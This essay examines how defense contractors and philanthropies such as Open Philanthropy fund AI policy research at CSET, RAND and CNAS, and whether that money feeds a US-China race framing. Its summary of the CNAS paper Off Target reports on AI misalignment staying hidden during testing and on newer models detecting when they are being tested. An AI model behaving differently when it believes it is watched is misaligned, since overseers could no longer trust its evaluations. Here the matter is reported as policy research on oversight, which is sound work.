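On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, an internal Pentagon think tank founded in 1973. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, which CNAS (2025) called "budget dust" by Pentagon standards. The closure also mattered outside the Pentagon because Hegseth cancelled the office's contracts, and the office had been one of CSBA's sponsors.

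If the Pentagon wanted experts to put China first, closing the Office of Net Assessment was an odd choice. CNAS credits the office's researchers with anticipating China's military challenge to the United States several decades in advance. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the closure benefits China because it weakens American analysis of Chinese strategy and makes miscalculation more likely.

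The budget was also too small for savings to be a convincing explanation. The office often took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, and The New York Times (2025) noted that this sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results for the military. That made it an easy target for officials who wanted quick results. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake*, called the closure "vendetta-driven."

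Hegseth gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in a way "consistent with" his priorities, according to Breaking Defense (2025). He evidently wanted more control over what the office studied. But the office was already writing about competition with China, so he didn't need to close it to get that framing. Much of its work was highly classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the closure interrupted any work on misalignment.

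### Harvard's military grants

The Pentagon also stopped paying for research with clear military value. In 2025 it halted grants to Harvard during President Trump's dispute with the university. Trump said he was trying to force change at leading universities, which he considered captured by "woke" thought and centers of antisemitism. Mike Stone of Reuters found that the grants had funded work on lasers, military medicine and defenses against weapons of mass destruction, among other topics. The defense software company Govini estimated that 103 grants, worth about $14 million in 2025 alone, would stop.

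One of them was a $6 million project on shape-changing structures with military uses, led by Katia Bertoldi, an engineering professor. Officials ended it at a critical point, which also disrupted programs at other universities. Trump's complaint was not about the content of this research, let alone AI risk, so Bertoldi could not have saved the grant by choosing a more military subject or writing more about China.

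## Philanthropic money for security-focused AI policy

Philanthropies, like defense departments and contractors, pay security experts to study AI. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded Georgetown's CSET about $102 million, roughly three times the total that the contractors in Quincy's tracker are known to have given 50 think tanks in five years.

Open Philanthropy worried mainly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future and therefore to preventing anything that might end human civilization.

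### Why fund security experts?

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI policy, explained the approach in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) with an example from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on what might happen to its nuclear arsenal. Ash Carter, a task force expert, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president. The senators then wrote a law with Carter's help, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the example to show how much benefit technology policy can bring, not as a model of the dangers of AI.

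Carter's report worked because senators were willing to listen to him. Open Philanthropy also considered the reputation of CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder. Before CSET's founding, it asked leaders in defense and intelligence about him and concluded that they found him credible. The rest of the founding team also had technical or government experience that few congressional offices could match. It included a data scientist from the Department of Homeland Security and William Hannas, who had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, after studying Chinese AI in Beijing.

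Security experts can also talk to both parties. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which the foundation published in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen call it a mistake to make safety a partisan issue, because American legislation usually needs votes from both sides. Republicans are probably more receptive to a former intelligence official than to a civil-rights lawyer.

The foundation also hoped to change how security officials think. In Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that these officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority." Danzig had argued in a report for CNAS that superiority is different from security because it doesn't prevent accidents or what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part. The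 foundation's examples of these effects were arms races and the temptation to strike first rather than risk losing a weapon. It warned that the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make such dangers much worse.

So the foundation's stated reasons for creating CSET were close to the opposite of race framing. But it also wanted CSET to study technology in "countries of interest" to American policymakers, and Muehlhauser named "great power technology competition" as a subject on which governments needed better advice. With that assignment, and with Hannas as its lead analyst, CSET was bound to write a lot about China.

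Muehlhauser acknowledged that he did not know which policies would help. He wrote that stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty," meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. This uncertainty was a reason to fund research and training before backing particular laws.

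### The grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon

The foundation first funded CSET in January 2019, with a grant of $55 million over five years. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, both for general support. CSET could therefore choose its own projects, and the foundation probably did not commission any of CSET's papers.

The foundation cared a good deal about who made those choices. In 2019 its staff wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and the $38.92 million grant came later, so they evidently decided that CSET was worth funding without him.

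After Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022, the foundation also funded his technology initiatives there, making its first gift in April 2023.

| Gift to RAND | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training, research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, research fund, RAND's graduate school, new center for China studies |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
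| 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

These seven gifts come to $42 million, and RAND also received $10 million for biosecurity research in May 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* both mention the China center, but neither states how much of the $13 million is for it.

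The foundation left all the gifts before September 2025 to Matheny's discretion, and he assigned some of the money to China studies. The safety foundation therefore did not commission the China center. Still, its staff knew about the center when they recommended more money for the same purposes in 2025, and they filed both gifts under risks from advanced AI. The September 2025 gift, by contrast, is for a specific project called Canary, which develops ways to test AI systems and shares the results with policymakers, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the foundation's grant record.

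In January 2022 Open Philanthropy also set aside $2.87 million for a fellowship that trains technology experts and places them in full-time jobs in Washington. The first class had 15 fellows working on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the program. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this.

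Some of the placements are in offices that don't focus on catastrophe. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists DARPA, the Commerce and State Departments, and the House Select Committee on China among the places where past fellows have worked. The committee called a hearing on the "AI Arms Race." A fellow there might write questions about Chinese chips or about systems that escape human control, and the list of host offices doesn't show which.

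#### The record since the change of name

Shortly before it became Coefficient Giving, the foundation published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which asked other donors for help. The paper says that a policy group's sources of money affect its "positioning and influence." Conservative groups, for example, benefit from having recognizably conservative donors. Many of the foundation's main grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from a single source. Few funders say so plainly that donors' identities affect how a group looks to its audience.

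In 2026 Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing. Its *Request for Proposals* closed on January 25, and its staff planned to spend more time finding gaps in the field themselves. That should give the foundation more control over which questions get studied, since applicants with their own ideas will have fewer open calls to answer.

CSET is less obviously dependent on the foundation than it was, and Coefficient Giving is not among the donors in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report lists gifts of at least $1 million each from Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation gave between $100,000 and $999,999. The defense contractor Leidos gave less than $100,000, and Danzig also gave a small sum.

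The foundation hasn't necessarily dropped CSET, since the list covers only gifts made in 2025 and CSET said in 2021 that its grants would last through that year. But the gifts on the list total at least about $2.4 million, while the earlier grants averaged over $14 million a year. If Coefficient Giving doesn't renew its support, CSET will have to shrink or raise a lot of money elsewhere, and it would be worth comparing the subjects it studies before and after.

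### Eric Schmidt's project

Schmidt openly wants America to compete, so any effect his money has on race framing is intended. He funds the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the successor to NSCAI, which he chaired. SCSP is a simple starting point for anyone asking whether philanthropy promotes the idea of a race with China.

Responsible Statecraft's opinion piece *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* accuses SCSP and its allies of wanting to build AI first and worry about the consequences later. It also points out that Schmidt started a company in 2023 to make AI attack drones for Ukraine. Schmidt therefore has both a commercial and a philanthropic interest in military AI, although he chaired NSCAI years before founding the company.

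Schmidt already gives some attention to AI safety, however. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, pays for research on misaligned AI, and he has warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Like Open Philanthropy, he supports work on both AI safety and competition with China, and he now gives to CSET as well. But SCSP's purpose is competition, while Open Philanthropy created CSET partly to warn officials about the dangers of competing single-mindedly.

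### From CSET to the chip controls

Critics who say that Open Philanthropy's money nevertheless intensified the race usually point to the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that these controls, among other things, stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China.

The early links between the grant and the controls are well documented. CSET opened in 2019 with the foundation's money, and its staff soon began to study chips. Saif Khan, a researcher there, wrote several papers calling for export controls to slow China's progress in AI. In September 2020, Matheny asked Congress for controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. At the end of that year, Muehlhauser listed Khan's work on the chip supply chain among research that he suspected had improved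 the odds of a good outcome from AI.

Several of these people then joined the Biden administration. Khan became a director for technology at the National Security Council in April 2021. Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security at the White House until he left for RAND. Ben Buchanan, another founding member of CSET, and Tarun Chhabra, who had also worked there, became White House advisers on technology. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the controls to a handful of people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office.

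Biden's staff spent two years preparing the controls, and Biden approved them by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Matheny was still at the White House then. So people from a center that Open Philanthropy had founded held relevant jobs while the controls were being prepared, and had already argued in public for a similar policy.

The socialist magazine Jacobin draws a much stronger conclusion. Its *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) calls longtermists "key players" in the decision, which is reasonable if it means only that some longtermists helped to make the decision. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) goes further and claims that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. The magazine infers this from where officials had worked and what they had written. Nobody has published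 a memo in which CSET gave instructions, or an early draft of the rule that follows a CSET paper.

Other people wanted the controls too. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) names Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the policy. Sullivan had not worked at CSET. NSCAI had called for controls on chipmaking equipment, but it is not a fully independent source of the idea because Matheny was one of its commissioners. The Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many advanced chips.

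It is hard to know how much the grant changed. Matheny had run a major intelligence research agency and might well have been offered a White House job without CSET. The grant more likely made a difference through CSET's research. Officials who want to restrict chips need to know which machines are essential, who makes them and which allies have to agree. CSET had spent two years collecting this information before the Biden administration took office. Without it, Biden's staff might have written a narrower rule or taken longer to write it. The government's internal drafts, if they ever become public, could show whether the staff relied on CSET's work.

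There is also no evidence that the foundation asked for the controls. Its 2019 description of the grant doesn't mention them, and its staff worried at the time that CSET might attract regulation of AI too early. In its 2025 appeal to donors, the foundation counted CSET's data on semiconductors among its successes but took no credit for the export rule. Alan Estevez, who as an under secretary of commerce ran the bureau that issued the rule, joined CSET's advisory board in October 2025, three years after the rule. His appointment is evidence of how close CSET and the government have become, but not of where the rule came from.

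### Fear of catastrophe or fear of China?

The best-known criticism of the foundation is about the AI fellows it funds in Washington, not about chips. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics told Politico that the network was pushing policymakers to worry about the end of the world and neglect harms that AI was already causing.

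Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once. If so, focusing on catastrophe would leave less time for everything else. Venkatasubramanian compared the network to Schmidt's, calling it "the same playbook."

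The critics also suspected a commercial motive. Some people in the network wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, which could protect the companies already in the lead. Moskovitz had invested in one of the leading companies, Anthropic, and the foundation had given $30 million to another, OpenAI. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would burden the richest companies most, and denied that the foundation's funders or grantees were after money. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

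Politico's most detailed example concerns Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. In April 2023, the month of the foundation's first gift, Alstott emailed a licensing plan to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the plan wasn't final and that the foundation's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The timing supports RAND's account, at least in this case. Alstott had already worked with Matheny in the White House, and a plan that had reached about 40 staff by April 19 was probably not a response to a gift made that month. This suggests a selection effect, in which Matheny and Alstott brought their concerns to RAND and the foundation then gave them money to act on those concerns.

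The main question about Horizon is also how it selects fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, doesn't send fellows to particular offices and has fellows who disagree about existential risk. But Politico found a document from 2022, when Open Philanthropy still ran the fellowship, that said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." The same document promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview, so an applicant could reasonably have concluded either that sharing those interests would help or that it wouldn't matter. In any case, people who care about catastrophic risks were more likely to hear of the fellowship and apply.

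Politico documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it had much less evidence that they pushed other subjects off the agenda. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee said its Horizon fellow worked on priorities that included "American competitiveness," and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking. These offices may have wanted to play down the fellows' influence, but if their accounts are accurate, two people whom critics suspected of spreading fear of runaway AI were working on industrial competition.

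Transformer's critical account groups CSET and RAND with Schmidt and SCSP, a cluster that appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some officials became convinced that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so they concluded that America had to stop China from building it first. In industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy," in which allied democracies build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals.

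Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's writer is a resident journalist. The foundation thus paid for an attack on the effects of its own grants. This is evidence that its funding doesn't silence critics, but only weak evidence, because a funder looks better if it occasionally has to tolerate criticism than if it never does.

#### Both criticisms at once

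The complaints from Politico's sources and Transformer are compatible, though they seem to accuse the same people of opposite things. Politico's sources were comparing catastrophe with domestic harms and didn't say that anyone had neglected China. Transformer objected to how officials framed the problem, and, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, someone who fears misalignment most may still favor racing.

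In the foundation's own account, Berger and Oehlsen list loss of control over AI among their greatest worries, along with bioweapons and authoritarian governments that use AI to entrench their power. They also think it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI." One of the proposals they praise, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would require large AI developers to adopt safety practices. Its sponsors evidently thought a safety bill would win more support with a title about American dominance.

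A reasonable argument for this combination is that controls on chips could slow China down and let American companies spend longer on safety without losing their lead. But the companies might instead use the lead to go faster, and China's government might take the controls as proof that cooperation is pointless. Open Philanthropy's staff warned in 2019 about the danger of pursuing superiority, but by 2025 they were stressing the democracies' advantage. Their explanation, that AI had become much more important in geopolitics since ChatGPT, is plausible. Six years of working with security experts they funded may also have influenced them, though nobody has shown this. A foundation can also want democracies to stay ahead without wanting a reckless race.

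Not everyone at CSET endorsed the race, either. Toner, who became its interim executive director in September 2025, has criticized the "groundless sense of anxiety" about Chinese AI and said it should not determine American regulation. But CSET also held a symposium in 2025 called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition." Its analysts reported that China was aggressively pursuing AGI, and that summer they ran a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a common subject among people who worry about losing control of AI. CSET told Politico in 2023 that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and the range of this work is at least consistent with that.

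Domestic harms are the most neglected under either criticism. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and that they are usually skeptical of regulation that does little about the worst cases. A group studying discrimination by hiring software would have trouble winning a grant by those standards. CSET's spokeswoman pointed out that some of its researchers emphasize AI's current harms. In 2025 three of them opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI, which would have blocked many rules against those harms. They argued that the plan would stifle American innovation and could endanger national security.

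## Defense and philanthropic money in the same institution

Besides creating CSET, Open Philanthropy funded institutions that defense contractors or the Pentagon already supported, most clearly CNAS. According to a review cited by Responsible Statecraft in 2021, CNAS received more from defense contractors between 2014 and 2019 than any of the other 49 think tanks reviewed. Over the following years, Open Philanthropy gave CNAS increasingly large grants for its work on AI.

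Defense and philanthropic money could interact in three ways. Philanthropy might offset defense money by paying for work on dangers that contractors have no reason to study. It might persuade security officials to consider misalignment by presenting it as a security problem. Or it might reinforce the race framing, since a foundation that funds a defense think tank will probably get more of the kind of work such think tanks already produce.

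All three could be partly true, but each would lead to different papers. If philanthropy offsets defense money, the papers it pays for should argue against what contractors and the Pentagon want. If it recasts misalignment, the papers should discuss misalignment mainly as a threat to military success. If it adds to the race framing, many of the papers should be about staying ahead of China.

### What each side gives CNAS

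Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a three-year award to CNAS in June 2025 for an "AI Security and Stability Program." Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists an earlier three-year award, from July 2022.

| | Contractors, 2019–2023 | Foundation, from July 2022 | Foundation, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | at least $6.6 million | $5.15 million | $8.32 million |
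| Average per year | at least $1.32 million | $1.72 million | $2.77 million |
| Purpose | not published | AI policy | AI policy |

The foundation's current grant is worth about twice as much per year as the contractors' gifts, but the contractor total is a minimum. CNAS's donor list for fiscal year 2020, reproduced in InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, places Northrop Grumman under "$500,000+," which Quincy's method counts as exactly $500,000. If contractors gave double the minimum, the two amounts would be nearly equal. Quincy's figure also leaves out any money from the Pentagon and from AI companies such as Google and Amazon.

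The foundation funds only AI policy at CNAS, while the contractors support an institute that also has programs on defense, energy and transatlantic security. If a fifth of the contractors' money went to AI, which is only a guess, that would be about $260,000 a year, less than a tenth of the foundation's grant. The foundation is therefore probably by far the larger funder of CNAS's AI work. But the AI researchers also depend on an institute that contractors help to keep open, so they have some reason to care about both funders.

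Not every philanthropic grant to CNAS is motivated by worry about military AI. In 2018, Carnegie Corporation of New York gave CNAS a two-year grant for a project on AI and international security. In describing the grant, Carnegie acknowledged scientists' calls not to militarize AI but said AI tools would "inevitably be used in warfare."

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes what the foundation is paying for now. The project has five lines of work:

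- dangerous AI capabilities, including misalignment and loss of control
- the governance of computing hardware
- the safety of US military AI
- Chinese decision-making on AI
- economic tools for shaping how AI spreads

CNAS wants to study "systemic risks from U.S.-China AI competition" and, in the next line of work, to "preserve U.S. advantage" in computing. Its reading list includes both "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" and "America Can Win the AI Race." The plan alone is therefore consistent with all three accounts.

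### Misalignment as a military problem

In March 2026 CNAS published *Off Target*, a paper about misalignment that Coefficient Giving had paid for. In it, Caleb Withers and two co-authors explain to a national-security audience how misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system usually improves as it becomes more capable, but a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things gets better at finding them.

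Misalignment can also stay hidden during testing. Withers and his co-authors describe an experiment in which researchers trained a software agent to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent learned to go right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still went right. Newer models may also detect that they are being tested. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor.

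The military has its own reasons to worry about how AI behaves. War puts systems in situations they weren't trained for, and enemies try to create more of them. AI companies usually train models to be honest and harmless, but soldiers and spies need systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force, and that do so only when authorized.

Withers and his co-authors want DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund basic alignment research. They also want agencies to run exercises in which testers act as an AI model working against its operators, and to consider buying from at least two developers so that a single misaligned model can't cause failures everywhere at once. They give misalignment much more attention than NSCAI's commissioners did in their 2021 summary.

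The argument fits the recasting account almost exactly. Withers and his co-authors quote the sentence about "imperfect alignment" from Hegseth's January strategy and call the urgency of recent policy "appropriate." They conclude that, as countries race to deploy advanced AI, the "decisive edge" will go to whoever has systems they can rely on. They do not recommend slowing military adoption or keeping AI out of any type of weapon. A contractor could accept most of their recommendations, although a company hoping to be the Pentagon's only supplier of AI models would dislike the advice to buy from two suppliers.

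Recasting the problem also narrows it. Withers and his co-authors say in a note that they use "alignment" only for whether a system pursues its intended goals, not for whether its effects on society are good. By that definition, a system that spies on citizens exactly as an agency intended is aligned. In the same note, they quote a broader definition from the Pentagon's AI office, which includes whether models represent "human preferences or values." The Pentagon's definition therefore leaves more room for moral questions than the one used in the foundation-funded paper.

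Open Philanthropy had tried this approach before. In August 2017 it paid for Danzig to write *Technology Roulette*, the CNAS report on technological superiority that its staff later drew on when they founded CSET. Open Philanthropy says the report was "intended for the national security community" and discusses the risks of losing control of advanced technology. It gave CNAS another $400,352 in September 2018 so that Danzig could keep spreading these ideas. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), by RAND researchers, similarly treats loss of control as a matter for emergency planning.

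It is harder to show that *Off Target* influenced officials. Congress passed the testing requirements in the 2026 defense act about three months before the paper came out, so the paper can't have caused them. A better test will come in June 2027, when the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models is due. *Off Target* recommends that the government treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability. If the framework makes that distinction, the paper may have had some influence, although other people have also been urging the Pentagon to take misalignment seriously.

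Coefficient Giving funds alignment research and paid for a paper that calls for the government to fund more of it. Palantir's sponsorship of the Atlantic Council's commission was similar. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell alignment research, so its motive is less commercial, but in both cases readers have reason to ask whether the funder chose people who already agreed with it.

### A CNAS paper that puts China first

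CNAS names its donors but doesn't publish what each gift was for, which makes it difficult to compare its AI papers that credit Coefficient Giving with ones that contractors paid for. Readers can't tell which papers the contractors' general support helped to fund. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, published a critical report on CNAS, and one of the report's writers asked in Responsible Statecraft whether the think tank was publishing work that promoted donors' interests without disclosing their support.

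Coefficient Giving also supported a paper that takes a very different view from *Off Target*, published three months later. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security." Remler works in the same CNAS program as Withers and previously led AI policy in a State Department office.

Remler sorts the dangers of Chinese AI into six categories, ranging from military modernization to the leverage China gains when other countries build their services on Chinese models. AI that escapes human control is not one of them. Remler leaves "uncontrolled autonomous behavior" to "a separate body of research," except where weak safeguards in Chinese models make the danger worse.

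He is also scathing about AI safety researchers, who he says have "ignored geopolitical imperatives." He calls proposals to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety for its own ends. He thinks Western experts have exaggerated the threat from American technology by fixating on American models. Coefficient Giving, which supports AI safety work, therefore funded an attack on the field, as it did with Transformer.

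The two papers imply different priorities for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Withers and his co-authors want it to cover alignment too. Remler wants it to publish a security assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of release, and asks Congress for at least $10 million to $20 million a year for this work. CAISI could in principle do both, but Remler says its budget is modest, so its managers might have to choose.

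Remler doesn't accept the race framing, though. He thinks comparing the two countries' models makes policymakers complacent when America's lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese system that could run a cyberattack by itself would be dangerous even if an American system were better. He therefore considers "winning the AI race" a poor guide to policy, but he still wants tighter export controls and restrictions on investment. A count of papers that endorse the race would leave him out, even though he puts foreign capability first.

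The foundation did not use its funding to impose one ranking on CNAS, since it paid for two very different ones. The authors' backgrounds and assignments probably explain more of the difference than the funding does. But CNAS's published plan included Chinese decision-making, so the foundation almost certainly expected work on China. *Red Lines* adds to the papers that treat China as the main danger.

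### RAND's philanthropically funded center

RAND has a different balance of defense and philanthropic money. It reported revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025. About $185 million, or 39 percent, came from the Air Force, the Army, the Secretary of War's office and other national-security agencies. Contributions and foundations provided $91 million, or 19 percent, and some of that came from foundations that specialize in health or education. RAND's clients included the Pentagon's AI office and DARPA.

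RAND does much of its philanthropically funded AI work in the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which it recently formed by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center with its biosecurity center. Two papers from 2025 have nearly identical funding statements, which name Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others. Both statements also list "income from operations," which presumably includes some of what RAND earns from clients, so defense money may have paid for a small part of even these papers.

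*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how rival countries could check each other's compliance with limits on advanced AI. It argues that extreme shared dangers, such as losing human control over AI, can lead even rivals to cooperate, as they did on nuclear arms control. But a country that limits its own AI needs to know that its rival is doing the same.

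The prisoner's dilemma set out earlier shows why checking matters. Suppose that its numbers are real amounts and that a country breaks an agreement in secret. It gets 4 until its rival finds out, and then both race and get 2. If the cheating stays hidden for a fraction *d* of the period, the cheater's average payoff is

4*d* + 2(1 − *d*) = 2 + 2*d*

compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating pays only if *d* is more than one half. Faster detection can therefore make restraint the better choice even for a selfish government.

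Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to detect cheating. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage. The methods that rely on people could be ready fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical ones until much more research is done. They also warn that governments could abuse verification to steal secrets or concentrate power.

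This paper is the best evidence that philanthropy offsets defense money. A weapons maker would have little reason to pay for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could replace some of the sweeping bans on selling chips to whole countries, a policy that many people defend as part of the race. Open Philanthropy also funded CSET, so it has supported both the case for chip controls and the search for something less blunt. The interests of defense and philanthropy still partly overlap here, because Baker and colleagues name DARPA as a possible funder of the research that verification still needs.

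Two months earlier, the same center had published *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), which warns that America's lead in AI is "at risk" because AI needs so much electricity. China has added an average of 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year since 2010, and the United States only about one. China finished a 1,287-mile power line in under three years, while a 732-mile American line took over 15 years to break ground. The paper refers to "strategic objectives like AI energy supremacy" and looks for ways to make the United States more competitive.

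RAND's researchers initiated this paper without a request from a client and funded it largely with gifts, so a Pentagon contract can't explain its framing. This is fairly direct evidence that philanthropic money can fund work that frames AI as a geopolitical race, although the donors may not have known that their gifts would fund a paper about power lines.

RAND's center also treated the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible danger. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts consider whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself.

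#### Would the advice survive without China?

Recasting misalignment in the language of competition is hard to tell apart from promoting the race. One test is whether the advice would still make sense if China had no advanced AI. Most of the advice in *Off Target* would, because a misaligned model endangers its own operators whoever the enemy is. *Off Target* uses competition mainly to persuade. Remler's advice would lose its purpose, and so would much of the energy paper's. Verification would still be useful for enforcing rules at home, as Baker and colleagues point out, though an international agreement requires another party.

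By this test, the recasting account fits *Off Target* well, while the other two CNAS and RAND papers on competition support the idea that philanthropy adds to the race framing. The offsetting account has weaker support. Baker and colleagues' paper makes an argument that a contractor would be unlikely to make, but there is no sign that CNAS or RAND produced less work on competition because of the foundation's grants. The money seems to have added subjects without displacing the old ones. Four papers are too few to show which kind is more common, and a fairer count would cover everything the two institutions published on AI before and after the large grants began.

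### The missing domestic harms

None of the five lines of work in CNAS's project is about discrimination, fraud or job loss, though CNAS's reading list includes "To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller," on AI tools that already threaten people's health and well-being. *Red Lines* presents surveillance mainly as something the Chinese government does or helps others to do. *Off Target* briefly mentions the illegal collection or use of intelligence in a list of possible failures.

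This is weak evidence about the funders, because CNAS is a national-security think tank and would probably not study hiring software no matter who paid for it. RAND is a better case because it has the expertise and the clients to study AI in schools, hospitals or police departments. It has long worked on health, education and crime, and its clients in 2025 included the Department of Education and the National Institute of Justice. The Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies provided $72.6 million.

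RAND's AI center nevertheless concentrates on other subjects. RAND lists energy, biology, security, computing power and technology policy among its research areas. One area is "mirror life," a potential form of life that would be built from mirror-image molecules and could endanger people, animals and plants. RAND lists no separate area for job loss, discrimination or fraud, although researchers could study these under technology policy. RAND staff who study AI in schools may well work in another division.

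CNAS and RAND have donors with different worries. This helps an analyst who wants to write about misalignment, but is much less help to one who wants to write about domestic harms, which neither contractors nor Coefficient Giving has much reason to fund research on. An analyst at CNAS who wanted to study how criminals use AI to defraud pensioners would probably need another donor.

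## Whether experts' risk rankings follow their funders

The CNAS and RAND papers are only examples of what two institutions published with particular grants, so they can't show whether experts with defense funding rank AI risks differently from experts without it. A direct test would be to ask many experts to rank the same risks, record who funds their employers and compare the answers. No published survey seems to do this for national-security funding. The nearest substitutes are surveys that record where experts work, and counts of how often people describe AI as a race.

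### Surveys of AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do within five years.

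Three risks tied for first place, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, "competitive dynamics," and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) followed. These gaps are so small that the order of the five means very little.

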